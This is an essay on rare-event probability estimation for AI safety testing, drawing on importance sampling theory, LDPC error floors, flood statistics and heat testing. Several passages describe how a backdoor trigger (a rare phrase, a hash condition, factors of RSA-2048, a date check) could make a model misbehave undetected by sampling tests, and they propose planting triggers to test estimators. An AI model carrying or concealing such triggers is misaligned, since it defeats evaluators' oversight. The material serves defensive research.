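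In the two-cause model, the demanding definition makes p practically zero, so any positive probability points to a hidden cause. That makes the result easier to interpret, but it also leaves the tester with no ordinary failures to count. The tester has to measure the estimator's errors on other, more common events, which probably do not share the hidden cause.

Someone who plants a trigger, or backdoor, trains a model to misbehave when its input contains a secret phrase, and can choose how rare that phrase is. Suppose testers use inputs of 33 tokens, picked uniformly at random from the 48,262 in the benchmark's vocabulary. A given two-token phrase would appear in about one input in 73 million, or about 59 times in 2³² runs. Adding a third token would reduce that to one input in 3.6 trillion, and the same number of runs would almost certainly miss the phrase.

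A phrase can leak or turn up in a search. A condition based on a hash is harder to find, because hashes are practically impossible to reverse. For example, a model could misbehave only when the hash of its input starts with 33 zeros in binary. This would happen for one random input in 8.6 billion, so 2³² runs would have a 39% chance of including one. No known search does better than trying inputs at random, and each extra zero halves the probability. An importance sampler that looks for gradually worse behaviour would get no guidance, because an input whose hash starts with only 32 zeros produces an ordinary answer.

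In a LessWrong post about low probability estimation, a former ARC researcher recalls a more extreme example from ARC's founder, Paul Christiano. A model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a code-breaking challenge. A capable model can check the factors by multiplying them, but testers who do not know the factors cannot write the input. A random guess would be right less than once in 10³⁰⁰ tries.

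In this case the estimator may be accurate. The failure is as improbable as estimated on any distribution the testers can write, but it becomes likely once somebody publishes the factors. Even a perfect estimate of q would not help, and training the model to reduce q would not work either, because the signal would be far too weak. According to the post, ARC acknowledges the problem and expects to need more sophisticated methods, but the post's author knows of no proposed solution.

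These constructed examples show that w can take any value, and that someone who wants to hide a cause can put it below whatever limit the testers can reach. They don't show that any deployed model contains such a condition.

### When the search finds only one cause

Even without a secret condition, an estimator can miss an ordinary way of failing because its search leads it to other failures. Logit Path Extrapolation could miss failures this way. It mixes the tested model with a less safe version and extends the trend in failures back to the original. In an example from a reader of the published method, the failure is insulting the user. The less safe version often says "numbskull" and almost never "buffoon". The tested model says "numbskull" once in a million answers and "buffoon" once in 100,000.

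To put numbers on the less safe version, suppose it says "numbskull" half the time and "buffoon" once in 100 million answers. With α as the share of the original model in the mixture, the approximate rates are:

- 10^(−6α) for "numbskull"
- 10^(3α − 8) for "buffoon"

The method samples at most 100 answers at each step when fitting its line, so it mostly uses rates above 1%, where α is below about a third. When α is about a third, "numbskull" is 100,000 times as common as "buffoon". The line fits well and predicts one insult in a million answers from the original model. The true rate is 11 in a million, because the trend bends when "buffoon" overtakes "numbskull" at an α of about 0.89, well past the last point used to fit the line.

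Importance sampling with the same less safe version does no better. In 1,000 draws, about half of the answers contain "numbskull", each with a weight of two in a million. The estimate is again one in a million, with a reported error of only 3%. "Buffoon" would have a weight of 1,000, but it turns up only once in 100 million draws. The method is still right on average, because a single "buffoon" would raise the estimate from a sample of 1,000 to 1, but nearly every sample contains none and gives an estimate 11 times too low.

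Simulation researchers knew about this problem long before language models. A standard way to design an importance sampler is to aim it at the likeliest way for the rare event to happen. In *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, Glasserman and Wang (1997) proved that this approach does badly in some cases. As the event gets rarer, the variance can fall more slowly than with brute force, or it can grow. It can also be infinite. In all of their examples, the event can happen in more than one way. Their alternative estimators give some weight to the less likely ways.

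A Gaussian example shows how such a sampler can look reliable. Suppose the score has a standard Gaussian distribution and counts as a failure if it is above 5 or below −5.5. A high failure has a probability of one in 3.5 million, and a low failure one in 53 million. The sampler draws from the same distribution, but centred on 5 instead of 0. About half of its draws are high failures, but only about one in 2 × 10²⁵ is a low failure. Because low failures have enormous weights, the sampler's variance is about 7 × 10¹⁶ times that of brute force.

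Yet a typical estimate from this sampler is quite good. With 1,000 draws, it misses 6% of the true probability, and its reported error is about 7.5%. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, similarly argue that, for events with two tails, a sampler aimed at the main tail can have infinite variance and still often perform better than brute force in practice. Missing a region does little harm as long as it contains only a small share of the failures.

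If the upper cutoff and the sampler's centre both move to 7 while the lower cutoff stays at −5.5, a high failure has a probability of about 1.3 in a trillion, so nearly all failures are now low ones. The sampler still misses them. Its estimate is about 15,000 times too low, but its reported error is still only 9%. The sampler's own statistics hardly change as the low failures, which are the hidden cause in this example, go from 6% of all failures to nearly all of them.

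Choi and Glynn explain that when a sampler has too few draws but still finds some failures, its estimate is roughly the probability of only the failures it can reach with that many draws. More draws bring more failures within reach and raise the estimate towards the true value. If doubling the number of draws brings no new failures within reach, the estimate stays about the same, and a developer might wrongly conclude that it accounts for all the failures.

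How many draws would be enough? Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that under fairly general conditions the number is roughly exp(L), where

L = the average, over all failures x, of ln(F(x)/A(x)).

Here F(x) is the probability of x among the failures, and A(x) is the probability that the sampler draws it. Failures that the sampler rarely draws make L large. With the upper cutoff at 7, exp(L) is more than 10³⁵. But calculating L requires knowing every failure and its probability, including failures the sampler has missed. Chatterjee and Diaconis admit that it seems pointless to ask this of someone who is using importance sampling because the target distribution is poorly understood.

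People usually keep sampling until the variance of the results looks small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, with high probability, this test will be met by some sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, not on the problem. Some problems need more samples than that, so the test must be wrong for some of them. Their limit on that sample size is over 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem is mainly a proof of principle. A simpler reason to doubt the test is that the relative standard error calculated from a sample of weights can never exceed 100%, even when the estimate is 15,000 times too low.

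They propose checking instead whether the largest weight is only a small share of the total, but they also construct a case where this check fails. Suppose the sampler chooses uniformly among a million points, while the target distribution gives just over half its probability to one point and divides the rest equally among the others. In 1,000 draws, the sampler has a 99.9% chance of missing the special point. If it does, every weight is exactly one half, so no weight stands out and the variance is zero, but the estimate of the total probability is 0.5 when it should be 1. The mistake is easy to catch here because probabilities have to add up to 1. With a rare failure, the total is the unknown q, so there is no known value to compare the estimate with.

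### Could the rarest failures still have ordinary causes?

However, many rare outputs may just be extreme cases of common ones. A token might be a model's top choice once in a billion inputs because several ordinary features happen to favour it at the same time. The causes would then be the same at every level of rarity, only in less likely combinations, and there would be good reason to expect a smooth error trend to continue.

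Some of the evidence fits this. QLD's loss rose fairly steadily across five bands of rarity, and Jones and colleagues' forecasts stayed reasonably accurate when extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. But both results come from events the researchers could measure. A hidden cause with a probability below the detection limit would not have changed either result, so they are evidence about p, not about w.

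Safety training may also make the reply less plausible for failures than for ordinary tokens. Developers train against the failures they can find, so as they remove more of the ordinary failures, a remaining failure is more likely to have some other cause. For example, suppose training cuts the ordinary failure rate from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, but its examples never include a trigger that has a probability of one in 10 billion. The trigger's share of the failures then rises from one in 100,000 to 9%.

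To support the reply, a developer would need to show that failures on the rarest countable rungs arise in the same way as the common ones, and that the mix of causes isn't shifting from rung to rung. Ruling out causes too rare to appear on any rung also takes evidence about how the model was made, such as secure control of the training data and some reason to think that training did not reward the model for telling tests from real use.

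A more ambitious reply is that an estimator could identify the cause from the model's internals without triggering the bad behaviour. Hilton hopes researchers would see the "is it 2032 yet?" branch inside the model and remove it. In his example, one neuron might check the president's name while two others check other details, and the model behaves badly only if all three are active at once. An estimator could find this structure and work out the danger even if nobody could write an input that activates all three.

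If each neuron is active on one test input in 1,000, then 65,536 runs will activate each of them about 66 times. If the neurons are also independent, the runs will almost certainly never activate all three together, but multiplying the three rates gives a probability of one in a billion. Similarly, an estimator that detected the branch might be able to treat the hash as random and calculate the probability as one in 2³³. Hilton suggests that such an estimator might even accept a distribution that nobody can sample from, such as all the inputs whose hash starts with a long string of zeros.

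Multiplying the probabilities works only if the properties are independent, though. The former ARC researcher imagines a model that fails when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, where each property appears in only two of 10,000 samples. The probability of failure would be 8 in a trillion if the properties were independent, but 2 in 10,000, or 25 million times higher, if they always occurred together. The correlation depends on what people write, so an estimator that uses only the model may be unable to detect it. ARC holds that an estimator needs no more information than the model has. The researcher thinks this is reasonable but, after a year at ARC, could not explain exactly what it means.

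Finding the branch may be harder than doing the calculation once it is found. In Hilton's theory, an estimator "might need the structure to be pointed out". He gives backdoors as the example, since there may be no efficient way to tell whether a model contains one. If so, the estimator would work only after somebody had found the trigger.

The methods that researchers have tested on the benchmark do not read internals in this sense. QLD and GA-AMLS start from activations recorded on random inputs. If none of those inputs sets off the trigger, the activations may contain no sign of how the model behaves when triggered. In that case, an estimator would have to work from the model's weights, or at least recognise the separate parts of the trigger condition when each is active on its own.

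Good evidence for this reply would be an estimate that responds to a cause of failure absent from the estimator's samples. Researchers could compare two models that are identical except that one contains a trigger of known probability w, where w is so small that none of the samples set off the trigger. If the estimator isn't given information about which model has the trigger, its output should still be close to p for the clean model and p + w for the other.

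## What can reveal a new cause before the rarest events are reached?

Engineers in other fields have extrapolated a trend in failure rates, found a second cause of failure at lower rates, and later observed the rare failures directly. The most complete record comes from error-correcting codes, where the second cause became visible at a rate of about one failure in a million.

### Error floors in communication codes

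Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes protect data in satellite television, 10-gigabit Ethernet and many other systems. The sender adds extra bits so that certain small groups of bits, called checks, each contain an even number of ones. Noise flips some bits in transit. The receiver's decoder passes messages back and forth between bits and checks until every check is even or time runs out. Each block of bits it cannot restore counts as a failure.

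Failures get rarer as the signal gets stronger, so signal strength works like the rising cutoff on a rarity ladder. The failure rate first drops very steeply, in what engineers call the waterfall region, and then much more slowly, in the error floor. *Error Floor Approximation for LDPC Codes in the AWGN Channel* (Butler and Siegel, 2014) describes the floor that MacKay and Postol measured on the Margulis code, which carries 1,320 bits of data in blocks of 2,640. The floor began at about one failed block in a million. Extending the waterfall to a signal-to-noise ratio of 4 decibels gives 5 failures in 10²⁰ blocks, which would be too low by about 11 powers of ten, since the floor in the older results would be around 4 in a billion there.

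The floor comes from small structures in the code that trap the decoder. *Design of LDPC Decoders for Improved Low Error Rate Performance* (Zhang, 2009) explains this with a group of three bits that all arrive wrong. Each bit belongs to three checks, two of which also contain another of the wrong bits, so the errors in those two checks cancel and the checks pass. Each wrong bit therefore gets two messages supporting its current value and only one opposing it, and the decoder never recovers. Engineers call such a group a trapping set. The ones that matter most in the Margulis code have 12 or 14 bits, and the code contains 1,320 of each size.

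Zhang could study these failures because he built the decoder in reprogrammable hardware. It processed up to 480 million bits a second, about 1,800 times as many as an optimised software version, which let him measure error rates below one bit in 10 billion within hours. For each failure, the hardware saved the noise that caused it and the decoder's last few states. Zhang then replayed the failures in software and sorted them.

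Failures in the waterfall were mostly random-looking patterns with many wrong bits. Failures in the floor started from a few wrong bits. Some then settled into a trapping set, while others oscillated, with the number of wrong bits going, for example, from 23 to 68 to 137 and back to 23. The noise behind these floor failures hit an unlucky combination of positions but was not especially extreme. Engineers already knew from a bend in the curve that something was wrong, and they found the cause by examining the saved failures. Zhang used this to add a correction step to the decoder, and the resulting chip showed no floor down to one wrong bit in 100 trillion.

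### Estimating each trap separately

Once engineers know the traps, they can estimate failure rates too low to measure. The standard method comes from a 2003 paper by Tom Richardson, which Vasić and Declercq, in lecture slides on error floors, credit with connecting the floors to trapping sets. It is a form of importance sampling aimed at one trap at a time:

1. Choose a trapping set.
2. Push the noise on its bits towards failure by a fixed amount s, and leave the rest of the noise random.
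3. Run the decoder many times and record how often it fails with exactly those bits wrong. Many traps overlap, and requiring an exact match avoids counting a failure twice.
4. Repeat this for several values of s.
5. Average the results, weighting each s by how often ordinary noise would push that far:

Pr(failure in this trap) = ∫ Pr(failure in this trap | s) × p(s) ds.

Adding up the traps' contributions gives the floor. In Butler and Siegel's cases, most of the total came from pushes of about five standard deviations, which ordinary noise produces about once in 3.5 million tries. They report that the method predicts floors accurately when the traps are known, and that it can predict failure rates orders of magnitude below the limits of direct measurement. They put those limits at about one failure in 100 million blocks for software and one in 10 billion for hardware.

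However, the list of traps can go out of date. Butler and Siegel found that much of the Margulis code's floor came from decoders clipping very confident messages to a maximum value. With clipping and a strong push towards a 14-bit trap, at least three in four failures ended in exactly that trap. Without clipping, fewer than one in 100,000 did, and the rest ended in a wide variety of mostly larger groups. Richardson's exact-match rule would have discarded almost all of these failures.

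To get an estimate anyway, Butler and Siegel ran 20 more rounds of decoding on the failed blocks, this time with clipping, which reduced most of them to known traps. They estimated an error floor of 2 in 100 billion at 2.8 decibels, about 100,000 times lower than earlier results. They state that this estimate assumes no other traps become dominant under the new conditions.

The known traps' shares of failures also changed. In Butler and Siegel's 2012 preprint of the same paper, the 12-bit traps caused 4.6 times as many failures as the 14-bit traps with tight clipping, 1.7 times as many with looser clipping and 0.4 times as many with none. A stronger signal lowered the ratio further. An engineer who had studied only the trap that caused the most failures in the old decoder would therefore have missed the one that caused more in the new decoder.

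Richardson's method for extending an estimate to stronger signals failed here too. It assumes that the chance of failure after a given push does not depend on signal strength. Without clipping, that chance fell as the signal got stronger, because the bits outside the trap could better correct those inside it. The direct estimate at 4 decibels was 4 in 10¹⁷, well below the value extended from 2.8 decibels.

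That is still 800 times the rate from the extended waterfall, so Butler and Siegel expect the improved decoder to have a floor too, but a much lower one. Their longest simulation took 8,600 hours and reached a rate of 1.8 in 100 million, with 154 failures, one of them in a 14-bit trap. They reasonably took this as very little sign of a floor at that rate. But a cause expected to dominate at lower failure rates had already appeared once among the rarest failures they could collect.

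### Floods and heat tests

Flood records can mix causes in a similar way. On some rivers, ordinary storms produce the highest water in most years and a hurricane does so once in a while. A 50-year record may contain only three hurricane floods, so a curve fitted to all 50 years mostly describes ordinary storms. Suppose ordinary storms overtop a levee with a probability of one in 10,000 a year and hurricanes with a probability of one in 500. If the two are independent, the combined probability is

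1 − (1 − 1/10,000) × (1 − 1/500) ≈ 1 in 476.

The largest floods may lie above the fitted curve, which is a warning, but if there are only three, they are easy to dismiss as bad luck. Weather records are a better clue because they usually show what kind of storm caused each flood. Hydrologists can sort the floods by cause, fit a curve to each group and combine the results. This works before the overall curve visibly bends, although the curve for hurricane floods remains very uncertain because there are so few of them.

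Manufacturers face the opposite problem when they test products under stress. To find out in weeks how long a component will last in normal use, they run it at high temperatures and extrapolate to lower ones. Many chemical processes have a rate proportional to exp(−E/kT), where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is an energy that depends on the process. Heat speeds up a process much more when E is large than when it is small.

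Suppose a component can fail through corrosion, with an E of 1 electronvolt, or through a cracked joint, with an E of 0.3. In an oven at 120°C, corrosion causes a failure every 1,000 hours on average and cracking every 10,000. At 40°C, corrosion is about 1,900 times slower and cracking only about 10 times slower. Corrosion then takes 215 years on average to cause a failure, but cracking takes 11. A manufacturer that attributed all the oven failures to corrosion would overestimate the component's life by a factor of about 20.

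Heat makes corrosion so common here that it hides the cracks. It can also cause failures that never happen in normal use, for instance by softening a plastic part. Opening the failed components reveals both problems. About one in 11 oven failures would be a cracked joint, so 20 failed components would probably include one or two.

Estimators that use a less safe version of a language model closely resemble the oven test. The altered model makes some failures much more common than others, and in the earlier "numbskull" example it hid the insult that mattered most. With both methods, the tester has to look at how individual failures happened.

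### Grouping the failures on each rung

Several checks for AI models follow from these cases. Researchers have carried out only some of them on language models:

| Check | Status |
|---|---|
| Group the failures on each rung by cause | Proposal, though researchers have inspected some extreme outputs |
| Estimate known causes separately and add them | Standard for error-correcting codes, a proposal for language models |
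| Plant a trigger of known frequency | Proposal |
| Compare estimators with different assumptions | Done on language models |
| Make suspected causes more common | Done for hostile users, a proposal for hidden triggers |
| Use networks with calculable answers | Done on untrained networks that are not language models |

Grouping failures by cause needs little extra computation. During the reference runs, the tester saves every input that causes a failure, along with any random numbers needed to repeat the failure. If a failure has a probability of one in 10 million, a run of 2³² draws would produce about 430 such inputs. The tester then sorts the saved inputs by cause and compares the groups from rung to rung.

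For inputs made of independent tokens, as in Wu and Hilton's benchmark, sorting failures by cause could be partly automated. The tester replaces one token at a time with a random draw from the same distribution and checks whether the model still fails. With 33 tokens and ten replacements for each, this takes 330 runs per failure. The tokens whose replacement stops the failure, and their positions, show how it happened. The tester then groups failures that depend on the same few tokens.

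Recognising a new cause in individual failures can be far more sensitive than watching the total. In the two-cause model, a hidden cause is detectable from the total only if it adds more failures than the chance variation in the number of ordinary ones. With 2³² draws and an ordinary failure rate of one in 100,000, it has to add about 414 failures, which is a rate of 97 in a billion. A tester who can recognise the cause needs only one example. The chance of seeing at least one is 95% when the expected count is three, which is a rate of 0.7 in a billion.

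The odd example is hard to find among some 43,000 failures, so on a ladder with a rising cutoff, it makes sense to start with the strictest cutoff. If the ordinary rate there is one in 100 million, the hidden cause still contributes about three failures, but among only 43 others. Its share rises roughly tenfold for each tenfold fall in the ordinary rate, until it causes most of the failures. The warning sign is therefore a group of failures whose count stays level while the others shrink.

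With importance sampling, the tester should add up the weights in each group instead of counting examples, because the altered distribution changes how common each cause is. A group with a few examples but large weights may account for most of the true probability.

By looking at individual outputs, Dorman and colleagues found that many of their least readable stories repeated one syllable. Comparing such groups across a whole ladder would be a natural next step, but its usefulness depends on how well the tester can tell causes apart. Zhang's failures differed plainly in how many bits were wrong and how that number changed. Inputs with a hash-based trigger, however, would look like any others, and the replacement test would show only that every token mattered. A cause with no examples in the reference runs cannot form a group.

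### Adding up the known causes

Grouping also supplies the list that Richardson's approach needs. For each group, a tester could build an altered distribution around its examples, estimate how often that cause produces a failure, and count only the failures that belong to the group. If every failure belongs to exactly one group, then

q = q₁ + q₂ + … + q_unknown.

Estimating each cause separately prevents a search aimed at one cause from drifting towards a more common one. It also lets each estimate have its own error trend and extrapolation, instead of a single curve that has to bend where one cause overtakes another.

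When causes overlap, adding their failure rates can count some failures twice. In the Margulis code, every 14-bit trap contains a 12-bit trap, so one calculation of the failure rate for the 12-bit traps already includes much of the rate for the 14-bit traps. Butler and Siegel therefore left the 14-bit traps out of that calculation. Language models would have many more such overlaps, since one prompt can be both hostile and misleading.

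Yang and colleagues measured how often three given words appear in an output in any order, and these events allow a test with known answers. The three words can first appear in six different orders, and every output that contains all three has exactly one of these orders. A tester could estimate the six probabilities separately, add them, and compare the sum with the reference for the whole event. If a single importance sampler had missed two of the orders, its estimate would be lower than the sum.

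For real failures, the sum leaves out q_unknown, so it is a lower bound, apart from errors in the individual estimates. For some codes on a simpler channel, where bits are either received correctly or lost, engineers can list all the harmful structures from the code's design and predict the floor accurately, but nobody has an equivalent list for a language model.

### Planting a trigger of known frequency

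The comparison of two nearly identical models, one of them with a hidden trigger, could use a secret phrase and run as follows:

1. Choose a phrase whose frequency in the test inputs can be calculated. With independent tokens, this is the product of the tokens' probabilities, added up over the places where the phrase could occur.
2. Train one copy of the model to fail when it sees the phrase. Give the other copy the same amount of training with a phrase that leads to a harmless response.
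3. Insert the phrase into many inputs and measure how often the failure follows. Multiplying this by the phrase's frequency gives w, the rate of failures from the trigger.
4. Run the estimator on both copies without telling its operators which is which.
5. Repeat this with rarer and rarer phrases until the estimator no longer responds.

Ordinary failures still require a reference probability p, but the trigger's contribution, w, can be calculated without counting failures. If the phrase occurs once in 10 billion inputs and causes a failure 90% of the time when inserted, w is 9 in 100 billion, even if no reference run contains the phrase.

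Comparing two copies also removes much of the noise, because the target's usual error cancels if both copies share it. Parulekar and Liu measured a spread of about 0.1 between runs, so with five runs on each copy, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.06. The tester could then detect a trigger that raised the failure rate by about a third, even though a single estimate might be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The extra training might change the usual error, so the tester should check this with several pairs of harmless copies.

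Of the existing estimators, QLD and GA-AMLS would probably miss any phrase too rare to appear among their recorded inputs. A gradient-based importance sampler could still find such a phrase if half of it pushes the model slightly towards the failure, but would have little chance of finding a trigger that has no effect on the model until it is complete. These predictions are based on how the methods work, and the test would show whether they are right.

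Passing the test would only be evidence about triggers like the planted ones. A phrase trained into a finished model may leave stronger traces than a cause that developed during ordinary training, which would make the test too easy. Researchers would need to vary how they plant triggers and include some that depend on meaning, such as an inferred date, although the exact frequency of those is harder to calculate.

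### Comparing estimators with different assumptions

If two estimators rely on different assumptions, a growing gap between their estimates suggests that at least one assumption is failing. The tester runs both estimators on every rung and plots the difference between the logarithms of their estimates against rarity. This comparison needs no reference probabilities, so it can continue past the sampling limit.

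Researchers have made many such comparisons on language models, though mainly to rank the methods. On hexadecimal text, QLD tends to overestimate and GA-AMLS sometimes badly underestimates, so the two would often disagree. The trained sampler of Yang and colleagues could estimate the probability of some events where transition path sampling failed, and of some where a method that reinforces the best outputs seen so far failed. On those events, the disagreement between methods would have warned a tester who had no reference value.

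On a single target, a gap between two estimates is informative only if it is enormous. If each estimator's error has a spread of 1 on the log scale and the errors are independent, the gap has a spread of 1.4, and it would not be especially unusual for the estimates to differ by a factor of 600. Averages over many similar targets are more informative, but a developer may be interested in only one failure.

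Agreement between two estimators is easy to overrate, because both can miss the same cause. QLD and GA-AMLS start from the same recorded activations, so a cause missing from those activations would mislead both. ITGIS and MHIS follow gradients of the same logit, so they would both be misled by a cause not reflected in those gradients. An estimator's own diagnostics also help little, because they reflect only the failures it has found.

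When one method returns zero and another gives a positive number, finding a real example of the failure proves that the zero is wrong. If a search finds no example, the zero could still be wrong, because the search may have missed one.

### Making suspected causes more common

If a tester suspects a particular cause, there is no need to wait for it to turn up. Its contribution to the failure rate is

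Pr(cause is present) × Pr(failure given that it is present).

The tester can build inputs that all contain the suspected cause, count how often the model fails on them, and multiply that failure rate by how often the cause appears in the original distribution. If one user in a million mentions a certain chemical and the model fails on one such request in 1,000, this cause adds one in a billion to the overall failure rate. A few tens of thousands of runs on the built inputs are enough for a rough estimate.

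Wang and colleagues modelled a population of users with an adjustable share of hostile ones and estimated the probability of a jailbreak, meaning a violation of the safety policy. They took their scores from the internal activations of Llama-Guard-3-8B, which acted as the safety judge. Their scoring method also worked on a second style of attack, with an average error of about 3%, but only after they measured its correction factor again on labelled examples of that attack. A correction measured on one cause may therefore not work for another, even when both are jailbreaks.

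Raising the share of hostile users can hide other failures, much as the oven hid the cracked joints. Suppose one hostile query in five causes a failure, compared with one ordinary query in 100 million. If one query in 1,000 is hostile, ordinary queries cause only about one failure in 20,000. A tester who also wants to know about failures from ordinary queries has to study those queries separately.

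A cause that nobody suspects is a harder problem. Hilton's proposal to randomise the details of an input, such as the president's name, helps when the tester knows the general kind of trigger but not the exact one. An audience member at his talk doubted that people could come up with the right distribution at all, and gave the example of ice cream. Someone who knew only what humans evolved to eat would hardly have predicted that they would want frozen food. Hilton answered with cases where the tester already suspects something, so the objection still applies when the tester suspects nothing.

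### Networks with calculable answers

Very small or random networks let researchers check estimators against answers that do not depend on a lucky sample. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* studied plain layered networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Its method runs no inputs through the network. Instead it calculates how each layer changes the distribution of the numbers inside:

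1. Start with the known distribution of the inputs.
2. Calculate how the next layer's weights change its averages, its spreads and correlations, and, if needed, higher-order quantities such as skewness. Mathematicians call these quantities cumulants.
3. Approximate the effect of the layer's nonlinear step on the cumulants.
4. Repeat this for every layer up to the output.

The calculation is exact for a network with a single hidden layer but approximate for one with more layers, and the approximation improves as the network gets wider and worsens as it gets deeper.

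The paper tests the method on rare events by estimating how often an output value would exceed 3 in networks 256 numbers wide. The method used about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. Its relative error was below 30% for probabilities around 2 in a million, which is 100 times too rare to appear reliably in that many samples. It continued to beat the alternatives down to roughly 2 in 100 million. The tests covered 205 random networks in seven bands of probability, which makes them a small rarity ladder.

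Random weights are unlikely to contain anything like a hidden trigger, so this success is weak evidence about new causes. But a researcher could easily add a trigger. Suppose a random network's output is roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and an output above 7 counts as a failure. The ordinary failure rate is then about 1.3 in a trillion. Now suppose the researcher adds a neuron that switches on when the input's value along one direction exceeds 6, which happens for about one in a billion Gaussian inputs. If the neuron adds 10 to the output whenever it is on, it causes nearly all the failures, and the true rate is about 770 times the ordinary one.

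A method that describes the output by its average, spread and skewness would almost certainly miss this, because the neuron adds only about one ten-millionth to the variance and one millionth to the third cumulant. The estimate would stay near 1.3 in a trillion, and no trend measured at lower thresholds would reveal the problem. The method would have calculated the neuron's one-in-a-billion firing rate correctly in the first layer, but it would lose that information later, when it merges the neuron with everything else. An estimator that kept unusual branches separate could get the right answer without ever running an input that switches the neuron on, and it could be tested on this network with little compute.

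Extending this to a trained language model is an open problem. The paper suggests treating a trained network's weights as a structured part, which training has selected, plus a random part. Its method has good guarantees only for the random part. For networks that have learned from data, or that an adversary has designed, the researchers think an estimator will probably need information about how the weights were produced, such as a record of the training.
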